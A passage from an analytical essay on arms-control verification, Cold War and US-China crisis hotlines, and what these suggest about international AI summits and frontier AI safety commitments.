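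The stations in Kazakhstan could help to get the correction right. They were off during Soviet tests, but they could record American tests in Nevada, whose yields the US government knew. Waves lose as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as they do in the other direction. Cochran said in 1987 that the first results were consistent with Soviet compliance. He wanted a test ban, and so did Paine, who had attended the Moscow workshop as a congressional aide and later joined the NRDC. But the congressional study reached the same conclusion from a much larger body of data.

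Better measurements did not persuade the administration. In June 1988 the director of its arms control agency still told Congress that violations were likely. The House of Representatives was more receptive, and in August 1986 it voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. The Senate did not agree to stop testing until 1992.

The administration also obstructed the American half of the project. The seismologists had colleagues, equipment and a signed agreement, but they depended on governments for visas. The administration refused to let the Soviet seismologists visit the proposed station sites in Nevada unless they first watched a demonstration of its preferred measuring method, and the Soviet government would not let them take part in one. They spent their seven days in the United States in California, where they and their American colleagues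 chose the sites from slides, rock samples and maps. Two years passed before the NRDC could bring them to Nevada.

No treaty in force required the Soviet Union to prove it had stopped testing. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, use the term demonstrative verification for the general approach of a state inviting others to confirm that it is keeping a promise. This works only while the state wants to demonstrate something. Gorbachev's halt ended after nineteen months because the United States had not joined it.

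### The governments' own experiment

The administration preferred a measuring method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower a cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the engineers estimate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The host has to let them in beforehand, so the method is useless against secret tests. Van der Vink and Paine quote a former Pentagon official who said that some people in the government saw this as an advantage, because time spent on such methods would make a complete test ban easier to put off.

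In May 1988 the two countries' foreign ministers signed an agreement to test the method in a Joint Verification Experiment. American and Soviet teams both measured an explosion in Nevada on 17 August and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The *Washington Post* reported that CORRTEX had put the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the legal limit, while the Soviet news agency said that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140. The American method had a stated error of about 30%, so its reading doesn't mean the United States cheated. But the result was awkward for officials who had spent years calling seismology the unreliable method.

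In 1990 the two governments agreed new protocols to the treaty, which provided for both kinds of measurement on larger tests and for exchanges of data. The treaty came into force that December, sixteen years after Nixon and Brezhnev had signed it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation attributes this to the success of the joint experiment.

The NRDC's project probably contributed less to that outcome than its admirers would like. The official experiment used different instruments and mostly different people, and both projects depended on Gorbachev's willingness to let foreigners in. The clearest result of the NRDC's stations was a larger seismic network. After the Soviet Union accepted three foreign stations, a consortium of American universities agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1988 to install more, and by 1993 it planned about 20 across the former Soviet Union.

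The official experiment also created new ties. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said its main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists, rather than the measuring procedures, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. These scientists had spent their careers designing weapons to use against each other's countries, and most would never have met without a government agreement to make measurements together.

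### "Doomed to work together"

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it left behind tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, more than a million kilograms of material for making them, and hundreds of thousands of nuclear workers, according to *Doomed to Cooperate* (Hecker, 2017). Many of those workers were soon short of money. In 1992 an engineer at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, took home about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. The plant's accounts allowed for small losses in processing, so nobody there noticed, and the police caught him by accident.

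Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bomb, when he and other American laboratory directors began exchanging visits with the heads of the Russian weapons laboratories in February 1992. CISAC's *Cooperation of U.S., Russian Scientists Helped Avoid Nuclear Catastrophe* reports that one Russian scientist told him they were "doomed to work together". Hecker took the title of his two-volume history of the exchanges from that phrase.

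The scientists began with joint physics experiments and moved on to protecting nuclear material. This meant fences, cameras and locks, as well as scales, seals and radiation detectors to track how much uranium a plant had. In the early years the Russian and American specialists decided much of this between themselves, with little money and few formal negotiations, and made rapid progress. In Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), Hecker attributed much of the success to "trust and personal friendship". That is plausible, because the Russians were showing foreigners the weak points of their most secret sites and had good reason to start with people they knew.

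But the friendships had limits. In 2001 Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that Russia had still not let the Americans into 104 of the 252 buildings that needed security systems. They also reported that the United States had installed complete or partial systems in 115 buildings, which held about 32% of the roughly 600 tonnes of Russian material that American officials considered at risk of theft.

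The exchanges also needed a legal basis. American engineers who brought equipment into closed Russian cities had to know whether they would owe customs duties and who would pay if something went wrong. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin settled those questions for American security assistance in general with an umbrella agreement in June 1992, which the two governments extended twice. A December 1994 agreement let the laboratories exchange unclassified information about warhead safety and security. A Russian participant quoted in *Doomed to Cooperate* (2023), who vetted proposed projects, could tell at once which ones were possible. He needed to sense what his own government would allow as much as he needed to trust the Americans.

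The umbrella agreement expired in June 2013, after Russia objected to its terms on liability. A narrower arrangement replaced it for some of the work, and that September the two governments signed a new agreement on nuclear research. Russia then seized Crimea, and *Epilogue* (Hecker, 2023) reports that from February 2014 both governments refused to authorise meetings between their weapons scientists or to let them attend each other's conferences. In December Russia told the United States that it would no longer accept help with security at its nuclear sites.

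The lapse of the umbrella agreement cannot explain the collapse by itself, because other agreements were in force. Hecker complains that these were "not exercised", but insists that the good will between the scientists had survived. If he is right on both points, the ties and some of the texts still existed in 2014, but together they could not keep the work going against the wishes of two governments. Hecker also says the exchanges had waned over the previous decade as the governments' priorities diverged, and the physicist Irvin Lindemuth considers whether American rebuffs and broken promises did damage too.

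Hecker's strongest claim is that nobody stole a Russian nuclear weapon and little material or expertise leaked out. He is judging his own life's work, and much of the credit must go to Russian guards and scientists who stayed honest when they were badly paid. Russia's economic recovery after 1999 also made theft less tempting. Still, somebody had to pay for fences and detectors in the 1990s, and Russian plant directors probably wouldn't have accepted them as early as they did from American officials they had never met.

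However, good will is a poor substitute for inspection. According to HSToday's summary of a GAO report, security improvements made at dozens of Russian sites over nearly two decades were unfinished when cooperation shrank in 2014. Little is now known about security at those sites, or about whether Russia has maintained the equipment that the United States paid for.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million in the Urals. The Soviet Union was secretly running a large biological weapons programme, although it had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. When news of the outbreak reached the West in 1980, American officials suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory called Compound 19. The Soviet government said the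 victims had eaten tainted meat. Its news agency responded to the accusation with an article entitled "A Germ of Lying", as the National Security Archive records.

Meselson, who had helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons in 1969, was one of the experts the CIA consulted. In Statecraft's interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he explains why the Soviet account seemed plausible to him. According to textbooks, people fall ill five to seven days after exposure, but in Sverdlovsk new cases had appeared for six weeks. A cloud of spores would have passed in hours, whereas a family could keep bad meat for weeks. Anthrax was also common among livestock in the region, and Soviet journals had published details about sick animals. Meselson noticed that four of the affected villages lay in a straight line, but thought a road might explain it.

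Meselson also had some reason to doubt American accusations. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying a toxin called yellow rain in South-East Asia, and he helped to show that the samples were bee droppings.

Meselson decided in 1980 that the only way to find out was to go to Sverdlovsk, and he asked everyone he knew for help. His cousin Martin Kaplan, a leader of Pugwash, introduced him to an official on the Soviet committee that funded military projects. The official said "Why not?", but withdrew after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. An American cardiologist then took a message to the Soviet health minister. The minister's assistant replied that he had gone to Sverdlovsk himself, to save Meselson the trouble, and had found nothing there.

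In 1986 Soviet officials finally invited Meselson to Moscow, where he met four doctors who had gone to Sverdlovsk to deal with the outbreak. Pyotr Burgasov, who had been deputy health minister in 1979, entertained him and his wife at a country house outside the city. In 1988 two of the doctors came to the United States and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 of the skin. Meselson and several other Americans who heard them thought the doctors had made "a plausible case" but wanted more evidence. Meselson published what he had heard, and critics called him a Soviet apologist. He says he had an open mind, and his repeated requests to visit Sverdlovsk support that claim. Yet in 1989 he told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, no country had stockpiles of biological weapons.

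The doctors' account could not show whether the story about meat was true, because the Soviet state would have sent them to tell it either way. Some of the people who repeated it may have believed it. Meselson remembers a Soviet diplomat who had to report the location of Compound 19 to the United Nations but could not get the coordinates from his own defence ministry, so he asked Meselson, who supplied them. Even an honest diplomat with so little information could not have told Meselson what went on inside the compound.

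A decade of contacts had failed to produce access, which came only after the Soviet Union fell. Yeltsin, now president, had asked his environmental adviser, Alexei Yablokov, to investigate the outbreak. Meselson knew Yablokov and had taken him out for crabs in Baltimore when Yablokov visited America. Yablokov said that Meselson could come if someone in the city invited him. Meselson telephoned an American physicist who had once worked there to ask how to reach a Russian colleague, who happened to be sitting in the physicist's office. The local university then sent an invitation, and the team went to Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and again in August 1993.

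The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but a member of parliament gave the team a list of 68 people who had died, which the government had compiled from KGB files to compensate their families. Meselson's wife, the anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin, led interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of them, and with 9 survivors or their families. The most useful question was where each person had been during the day in early April 1979.

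Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues mapped the answers in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). Of the 66 patients whose homes and workplaces they knew, 60 had lived or worked in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19 to the edge of the city. Six villages where animals had died of anthrax lay along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

Five of the patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended military classes inside the strip, beginning on Monday 2 April. The first recorded patient fell ill on 4 April, so the release could have happened on only a few days. Weather records from the local airport showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of 2 April, but from that direction in fewer than 2% of the reports for the rest of the month. Tainted meat would not explain why the cases lay along the path of the wind.

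The study also explained the six weeks of new cases, which had been the best argument for contaminated meat as the cause. Experiments on monkeys had shown that spores can survive in the lungs for weeks before they cause disease. If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, the most common delay before a fatal illness was nine or ten days, and the longest was 43. The escaped spores may have weighed less than a gram.

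Yeltsin had already said in May 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak, but he gave no details, and the head of his own committee on biological disarmament then expressed doubt. Yeltsin's statement was true, but it was still only one more assurance from an official. With the map, readers could judge the cause without having to choose between the two officials' accounts.

The convention did little better than the personal assurances, because it gave nobody the right to inspect Compound 19. It did at least define what the Soviet Union had done wrong. In September 1992 Russia promised Britain and the United States access to non-military biological sites, but foreign inspectors have never entered the military laboratories.

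### Access, knowledge and permission

The weather records that helped to solve the Sverdlovsk case had been available in the West from the start, but they were useless until somebody knew where the victims had been on 2 April. To find that out, the team needed a rector's invitation, a politician's list and a welcome in people's homes. Relationships were valuable in Sverdlovsk, as in Kazakhstan and the Russian laboratories, when they helped people get to the evidence. When Meselson's contacts could offer him only their word, they left him more confident in a false story than he should have been.

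An agreed text can also settle a question that a visit cannot. In 1987 Velikhov and Cochran took three members of Congress to the Krasnoyarsk radar, which American officials suspected was part of a missile defence system. The visitors could see that its wavelength was too long for guiding interceptors and that nothing protected it from nearby nuclear explosions. Von Hippel and colleagues report that they concluded it was there to give early warning of an attack. But the radar's position deep inside the country broke the ABM Treaty even if it was only for early warning. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and workers began to tear the radar down.

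A deal to turn Russian warheads into fuel combined personal contact, measurement and a text. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, the American physicist Thomas Neff approached Mikhailov, who had led the Soviet team in Nevada and was now deputy minister of atomic energy. Neff suggested that Moscow dilute the uranium from its surplus warheads and sell it to power stations. The two governments signed an agreement in 1993, under which American monitors could check the dilution at Russian plants. By 2013 Russia had diluted 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium, from about 20,000 warheads, and earned roughly $17 billion. The money no doubt did much to sustain the deal through the wars in Kosovo, Iraq and Georgia. Mikhailov left office in 1998, and the shipments continued for another fifteen years.

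## Whether ties and hotlines work in a crisis

Many people who value AI forums for the contacts they create are thinking of an emergency in which an official must reach someone on the other side within hours. American officials have tried to reach people in Moscow and Beijing in such emergencies many times since 1962. They have sometimes failed to reach people they had known for years and got through to others they hardly knew.

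A crisis channel consists of equipment that carries the message, a procedure for handling it, people at each end who know what to do with it, and leaders willing to answer. Any of these can fail while the others work.

The Washington–Moscow hotline failed when a Danish bulldozer driver cut its cable near Copenhagen, and again when a Finnish farmer ploughed it up. The procedure for using it nearly failed in June 1967, when the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, first used the hotline in a crisis. By Robert McNamara's account, the line ended at the Pentagon, and officers had to improvise a connection to the White House. A hotline also depends on the people at each end. China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, disappeared from public view in August 2023, about two months before the government dismissed him, and during that time a foreign official with a working line to him would have had nobody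 to talk to. In 1999 the Chinese president did not speak to the American president for about a week after American aircraft bombed a Chinese embassy, even though he had a direct line to Washington.

Suppose that the equipment works 99% of the time, the procedure and the people are each reliable 90% of the time, and the other government is willing to answer in 25% of crises. These figures are invented, but if the chances are independent, a call succeeds about 20% of the time. Perfecting the equipment, the procedure and the people would raise that only to 25%, while doubling the other government's willingness to answer would raise it to about 40%. A forum can easily supply names and can help to draft a procedure, but how much its ties help in a crisis depends mostly on whether they also make the other government more willing to answer.

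### Robert Kennedy and Anatoly Dobrynin

In October 1962, after American aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, the two governments had no quick way to talk. A letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, later recalled that his embassy handed its coded cables to a telegraph company's messenger, who came on a bicycle.

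On the night of 27 October, Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, asked Dobrynin to meet him. Dobrynin reported their conversation to Moscow in *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962). Kennedy said that an American reconnaissance plane had just been shot down over Cuba and that the military wanted to return fire. When Dobrynin asked about the American missiles in Turkey, Kennedy replied that the president could remove them but could not discuss it in public. According to an account published by the National Security Archive, an open trade would have looked to the public and to NATO allies like a concession to blackmail. The next day Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

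An agreed text would have defeated the purpose, but Khrushchev still wanted one and sent a letter recording the understanding about Turkey. *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962) reports that Kennedy confirmed the understanding on 30 October but returned the letter. The United States kept its unwritten promise and removed its missiles from Turkey by the following April. But the men who had made the promise were still in office, and Moscow would have found it much harder to hold a new president to a promise that American officials denied for decades.

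Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin were not old friends. Dobrynin had been ambassador for about seven months. In September he had assured Kennedy that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba, which he believed because his own government had told him nothing about them. Kennedy had a much closer Soviet contact in Georgi Bolshakov, a military intelligence officer working under cover as a journalist, whom he had met dozens of times since May 1961. Bolshakov had passed on similar assurances, also apparently in good faith. The closer relationship had therefore misled the Kennedys, and in the worst week of the crisis they turned to Dobrynin, even though his assurance had also proved false.

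Dobrynin was useful because of his position. He could be sure that Robert Kennedy spoke for the president, and Kennedy could be sure that a cable from the ambassador would reach Khrushchev. The two Frenchmen who carried Kissinger's messages to Hanoi in 1967 had a real friendship at one end of their channel, but the person at the other end had much less authority than Kennedy or Dobrynin.

How much the meeting changed is also uncertain. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, working from Soviet records, argue that before Khrushchev learned of the concession on Turkey, he had already decided to accept the president's public offer not to invade Cuba. If they are right, the private meeting made his retreat quicker and less humiliating but did not cause it.

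### A hotline between strangers

In June 1963 the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct link. Their *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) made each government responsible for keeping the link working on its own territory and for delivering messages promptly to its leader. The link used telegraph circuits by cable and radio, and a 1971 update added two satellite circuits, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. The leaders exchanged typed messages instead of speaking, so translators had time to work and nobody had to improvise.

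The American position, which FAS reproduces, was that the governments should generally keep the hotline for emergencies, when events moved too fast for normal consultation. Its first serious test was the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when President Johnson and Kosygin exchanged about 20 messages in six days. After Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Johnson used the hotline to tell Kosygin why American aircraft were flying towards the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders nearby might have thought the Americans were joining the war.

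Johnson and Kosygin first met two weeks later, at Glassboro, so the exchange is a fairly clean example of an agreement and a hotline working without a personal tie between the leaders who used them. Both governments had a strong interest in staying out of the war, and they had agreed four years earlier where to send messages. Johnson did have Llewellyn Thompson, his ambassador to Moscow, beside him to help interpret Kosygin's messages. Thompson's long contact with Soviet leaders had given him a skill that the memorandum could not provide, but that skill did not require any of them to trust him.

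### Rules for the two navies

The hotline connected leaders, so it could do little to stop a ship's captain from starting a crisis. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly cut across each other's paths, and each side's aircraft flew low over the other's ships. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan on two successive days.

Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, each navy promised to keep its ships clear of the other's formations, to signal its intentions, and not to simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The two governments had to exchange information about collisions through their naval attachés, hold a review within a year, and consult every year after that. Officers brought charts and photographs of the worst encounters to these meetings and argued about who had broken which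 rule.

The most often quoted figures, from the American side, are more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 in the year to June 1983. Outsiders can't check these numbers because there is no public list of incidents, and "serious" may not have meant the same thing in both periods. Still, a general improvement in relations doesn't explain the fall, because 1983 was one of the worst years of the Cold War. The Soviet navy was also larger and sailed further by then, so there should have been more encounters that could go wrong.

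Ties probably helped, because admirals who met every year could complain about a reckless captain without making a diplomatic protest. But they met because of the text, and so did their successors. The talks continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. In 1985 a quarrel over the shooting of an American officer in East Germany delayed the annual meeting, but the two navies held it later that year.

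Both navies also wanted the rules to work, because incidents at sea were causing minor damage to their ships and occasionally risking lives for very little gain. But the agreement gave no protection where the governments disagreed on something that mattered to them. In February 1988, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. The captains knew the rules, but they collided because the Soviet government wanted to assert its claim to those waters.

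### The two generals

The best modern evidence that ties help in a crisis is two phone calls from General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, to his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. In October 2020, shortly before the American presidential election, intelligence reports suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. Milley called Li on 30 October. *Peril* (2021), a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, reports that he assured Li that no attack was coming and reminded him that they had known each other for five years. Milley called again on 8 January 2021, two days after rioters stormed the US Capitol, to say that the American government was stable.

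Milley evidently thought the five years were worth mentioning, and Li may have found the reassurance easier to believe from somebody he knew. But Milley could have said the same thing even if it were untrue, so Li would have been foolish to rely on it alone. He did not have to, because the Pentagon had reportedly sent Beijing a similar message by another route earlier in October, and the two militaries' new working group on crisis communications had first met on 28 and 29 October. No published Chinese record shows what Li told his superiors, or whether they had been considering anything dangerous.

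Milley told the Senate in 2021 that the Chinese side had requested the January call on 31 December. The call took eight days to arrange, which was fast enough to address a general worry about American intentions but would be far too slow after a collision between aircraft.

A harder test of the same relationship came in August 2022. Milley and Li still held their posts and had spoken by video on 7 July. Then Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, and China responded with large military exercises around it. Politico reported that senior Chinese officers did not return repeated calls from Milley and the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin.

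This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the subject allows. A month later, the two generals still knew each other and still had the equipment to talk, but what Beijing wanted had changed. Li may have been willing to talk to Milley, but it was not his decision.

After *Peril* came out, Donald Trump and several Republican senators accused Milley of disloyalty for making the calls. Milley answered that the calls were part of his job and that senior Pentagon officials had known about them. Kelman worried that his workshop participants could lose standing at home, and generals face the same risk.

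### Three calls to Beijing

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military office. Lim and Kok write that American officials then could not reach their Chinese counterparts. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin, who did not speak to him until 14 May.

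The American and Chinese governments had agreed on a direct line between their presidents the year before. Clinton and Jiang had exchanged state visits in 1997 and 1998 and, by most accounts, got on well. But crowds were throwing stones at the American embassy in Beijing, and Jiang would have looked weak if he had talked with Clinton while the bodies were coming home. The friendship may have made their eventual conversation easier, but as far as anyone can tell, it didn't make it happen any sooner.

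On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island without permission. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded American forces in the Pacific and had dealt with senior Chinese officers for years. Even so, he did not get a meeting with a senior Chinese official until about twelve hours after the collision.

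The United States and China also had a written agreement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which had provided since 1998 for regular talks on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air. The South China Morning Post cites the collision as the crisis that exposed its limits. Unlike the American-Soviet agreement of 1972, the agreement contained hardly any rules for pilots. It also provided no way to reach a decision-maker in an emergency.

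China held the 24 Americans for eleven days, until a letter from Prueher to the Chinese foreign minister secured their release. Prueher wrote that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without verbal clearance. Chinese officials could present this as an apology, while American officials could insist that they had not admitted fault. Prueher's knowledge of China presumably helped with the wording, so the tie may have been more useful on the eleventh day than in the first twelve hours.

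In the third case, American fighters shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023, after it had crossed the United States. China said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course, and the United States said it was for spying. Soon afterwards, Austin asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and its defence ministry said the shooting had not created the right atmosphere to talk. That June, China also refused Austin a proper meeting with Wei's successor in Singapore, and the two spoke only briefly at a dinner, as Reuters' *China's snub of US military leader highlights escalation risk* (2023) describes.

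Austin and Wei had met twice in 2022, so they were not strangers. Beijing kept the military line closed but continued to talk through diplomats. The American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich two weeks after the United States shot down the Chinese balloon.

### Why nobody answers

One explanation is that Chinese officers have no authority to speak. An Asia Society fellow told Semafor that officers at every level need Beijing's approval for whatever they say. An American colonel can tell a foreign caller what he knows and apologise for what he doesn't, but a Chinese colonel who did so might end his career. This explains the first twelve hours in 2001 well, since leaders in Beijing were probably still waiting for a reliable report from Hainan. It explains 1999 poorly, because Jiang was himself the leader, though he may have wanted his colleagues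 to agree on a line. It doesn't explain 2023, when the defence ministry gave Austin a clear refusal.

Another explanation is that Beijing thinks crisis rules make American patrols safer and therefore more frequent. Chinese officials have compared the rules to seat belts for a speeding driver. This argument has some merit. During the Cold War, the American and Soviet navies followed each other around the world, so both gained from the rules. But American ships and aircraft operate near China far more often than Chinese ones do near the United States, so a rule that makes such encounters less frightening mostly helps the United States.

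But this objection didn't stop China from accepting rules for encounters at sea in 2014 and in the air in 2015. It may weaken as the Chinese navy sails further from home. And it hardly applies to the balloon, which was a Chinese craft over American territory.

The explanation that covers the most cases is that governments use silence as a signal. A Carnegie Endowment commentary notes that China suspended crisis communications during the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 and again in 1999 and 2001. Refusing a call carries some risk for the side that refuses, so it is a more believable sign of anger than an angry statement. It can also help in bargaining. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that somebody who cannot receive a threat cannot give in to it. A government that doesn't answer also avoids requests for concessions and leaves the caller to worry about what it will do next.

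If this is right, we would expect China to stop answering when the United States does something it wants to punish, and to start again when its leaders decide the punishment has gone on long enough. China has roughly followed this pattern since 2022. DW reports that China cut military contact after Pelosi's visit and that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to restore it in November 2023. A year later, after a sale of American weapons to Taiwan, the Chinese defence minister declined to meet Austin. This was the first such breakdown since the talks resumed, according to *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024). The calls of 2020 and 2021 also fit, because China was the side that wanted reassurance at the time.

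The weakness of this explanation is that almost any refusal looks like a signal afterwards. It would count against the explanation if China had refused a call when its own leaders were frightened and badly needed information, but there is no clear case of that. The three explanations can also be true together. An officer who has no authority may be waiting for leaders who have decided to wait.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If duty officers lack the authority to respond, a written procedure could help a great deal, because it might let them confirm that a message has arrived and say when a reply will come without asking anyone. If Beijing dislikes the patrols or wants its silence to hurt, a better procedure will change little, and more social contact between generals will probably change even less.

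### When the people leave

Even a good tie lasts only as long as both people keep their jobs. Li Zuocheng left his post in the autumn of 2022. His successor, Liu Zhenli, spoke to Milley's successor, Charles Brown, in December 2023, the first call between the two countries' top officers in over a year. Trump dismissed Brown in February 2025, and China placed Liu under investigation in January 2026. Li Shangfu lasted seven months as defence minister. An AI company or ministry that spends years cultivating senior Chinese officials should expect to lose many of those contacts this way.

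The main thing to survive these departures was a schedule of meetings. Kuramitsu (2024) reports in *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications* that defence officials met at the Pentagon in January 2024, after the two presidents' agreement in 2023. In May, Austin and the new Chinese minister, Dong Jun, talked for over an hour in Singapore. Austin said that phone calls between military commanders would resume, and he welcomed plans to convene a working group on crisis communications by the end of the year (Teng and Abbugao, 2024). In November 2025, under a different president and defence secretary, officers held the twice-yearly maritime talks in Honolulu, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (2025). The maritime talks were held under the same 1998 agreement that had been of little use in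 2001 and that China had suspended in 2022.

American officials credit both people and politics. In a speech at the Chinese embassy in July 2026, Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, thanked two Chinese generals by name and called their commitment vital (*DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*). He also said he wanted the communication to endure "regardless of broader strategic dynamics", which it has largely failed to do so far. At the same event the Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, listed four "red lines" that Washington should not challenge: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development (Robson, 2026). The list is a fair guide to which disputes might lead China to stop answering again.

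The improvement could also depend on people higher up. *Claims Hegseth 'on verge of losing job' raise questions* (The Star, August 2026) reported that Trump was losing patience with Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, over the stalled war with Iran. Hegseth had agreed with Dong the previous autumn to set up new military channels, so the article raised the question of how his departure would affect defence ties with China.

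A written agreement is meant to reduce this dependence. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). The summit also produced the plan for a separate channel for AI incidents. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, sees the emphasis on working-level contacts as an effort to make the stability between the two leaders "more durable and institutionalized".

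The working group on crisis communications met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) says the officials discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly. Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026) reports that the Chinese defence ministry called it the group's fourth meeting and spoke of avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation". Neither side announced that the memorandum was ready.

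A US-China memorandum on preventing military incidents was still under negotiation on 15 November. A Russian news item, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026), relays a South China Morning Post report that the two sides hoped to reach agreement before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, and that disagreements inside the American administration were slowing the talks. The presidents met there on 19 November, and Xi said that relations were on a stable and positive course, according to China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Neither side appears to have signed the memorandum by early December.

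## What the AI summits changed

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023 and have chosen hosts for the next two, even though the summits have no permanent staff and each host decides whom to invite and what to discuss. The summits also have no agreement like the 1998 one that gives the American and Chinese militaries a reason to keep holding maritime talks.

### Four summits and their texts

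| Summit | Main text | Who signed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on the risks of the most advanced AI | 28 countries and the EU | No leading AI power |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration by leaders | 10 countries and the EU | China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministerial statement on severe risks | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | DeepSeek and Alibaba, among others |
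| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | About 90 countries and organisations | Roughly 30 of the countries that attended |

The first and last of these texts are the only ones that both the United States and China signed. At Bletchley Park, the UK government (2023) got both countries to recognise that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, carries risks that governments need to tackle together. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, reports that China did not sign the Seoul Declaration but did sign in Paris.

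The two governments that refused to sign the Paris statement had nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security.

A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 endorsing countries and organisations, while Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU. The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". As the argument of Downs and colleagues would suggest, a less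 demanding text drew more signatories.

Geneva will host the next summit, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) names Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as the government's delegate for the summit. The United Arab Emirates is to host in 2028, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

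It is hard to trace much to the general declarations. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that governments also use summits as a "hook" for their own announcements. The United States, for example, issued an executive order on AI just before Bletchley. Officials had worked on it for months, so the summit probably affected its date more than its content.

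The Seoul summit is a better test because it produced three specific promises. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks, governments promised to work out shared thresholds for severe risks, and some governments promised to connect their AI safety institutes. Many of the same officials were involved in all three, so their relationships alone can't explain why the results differed so much.

### Twenty companies and one deadline

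In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company promised to assess the severe risks of its models and to set thresholds at which it would consider those risks intolerable. It also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). By the Paris summit, each company had to publish a framework explaining all this.

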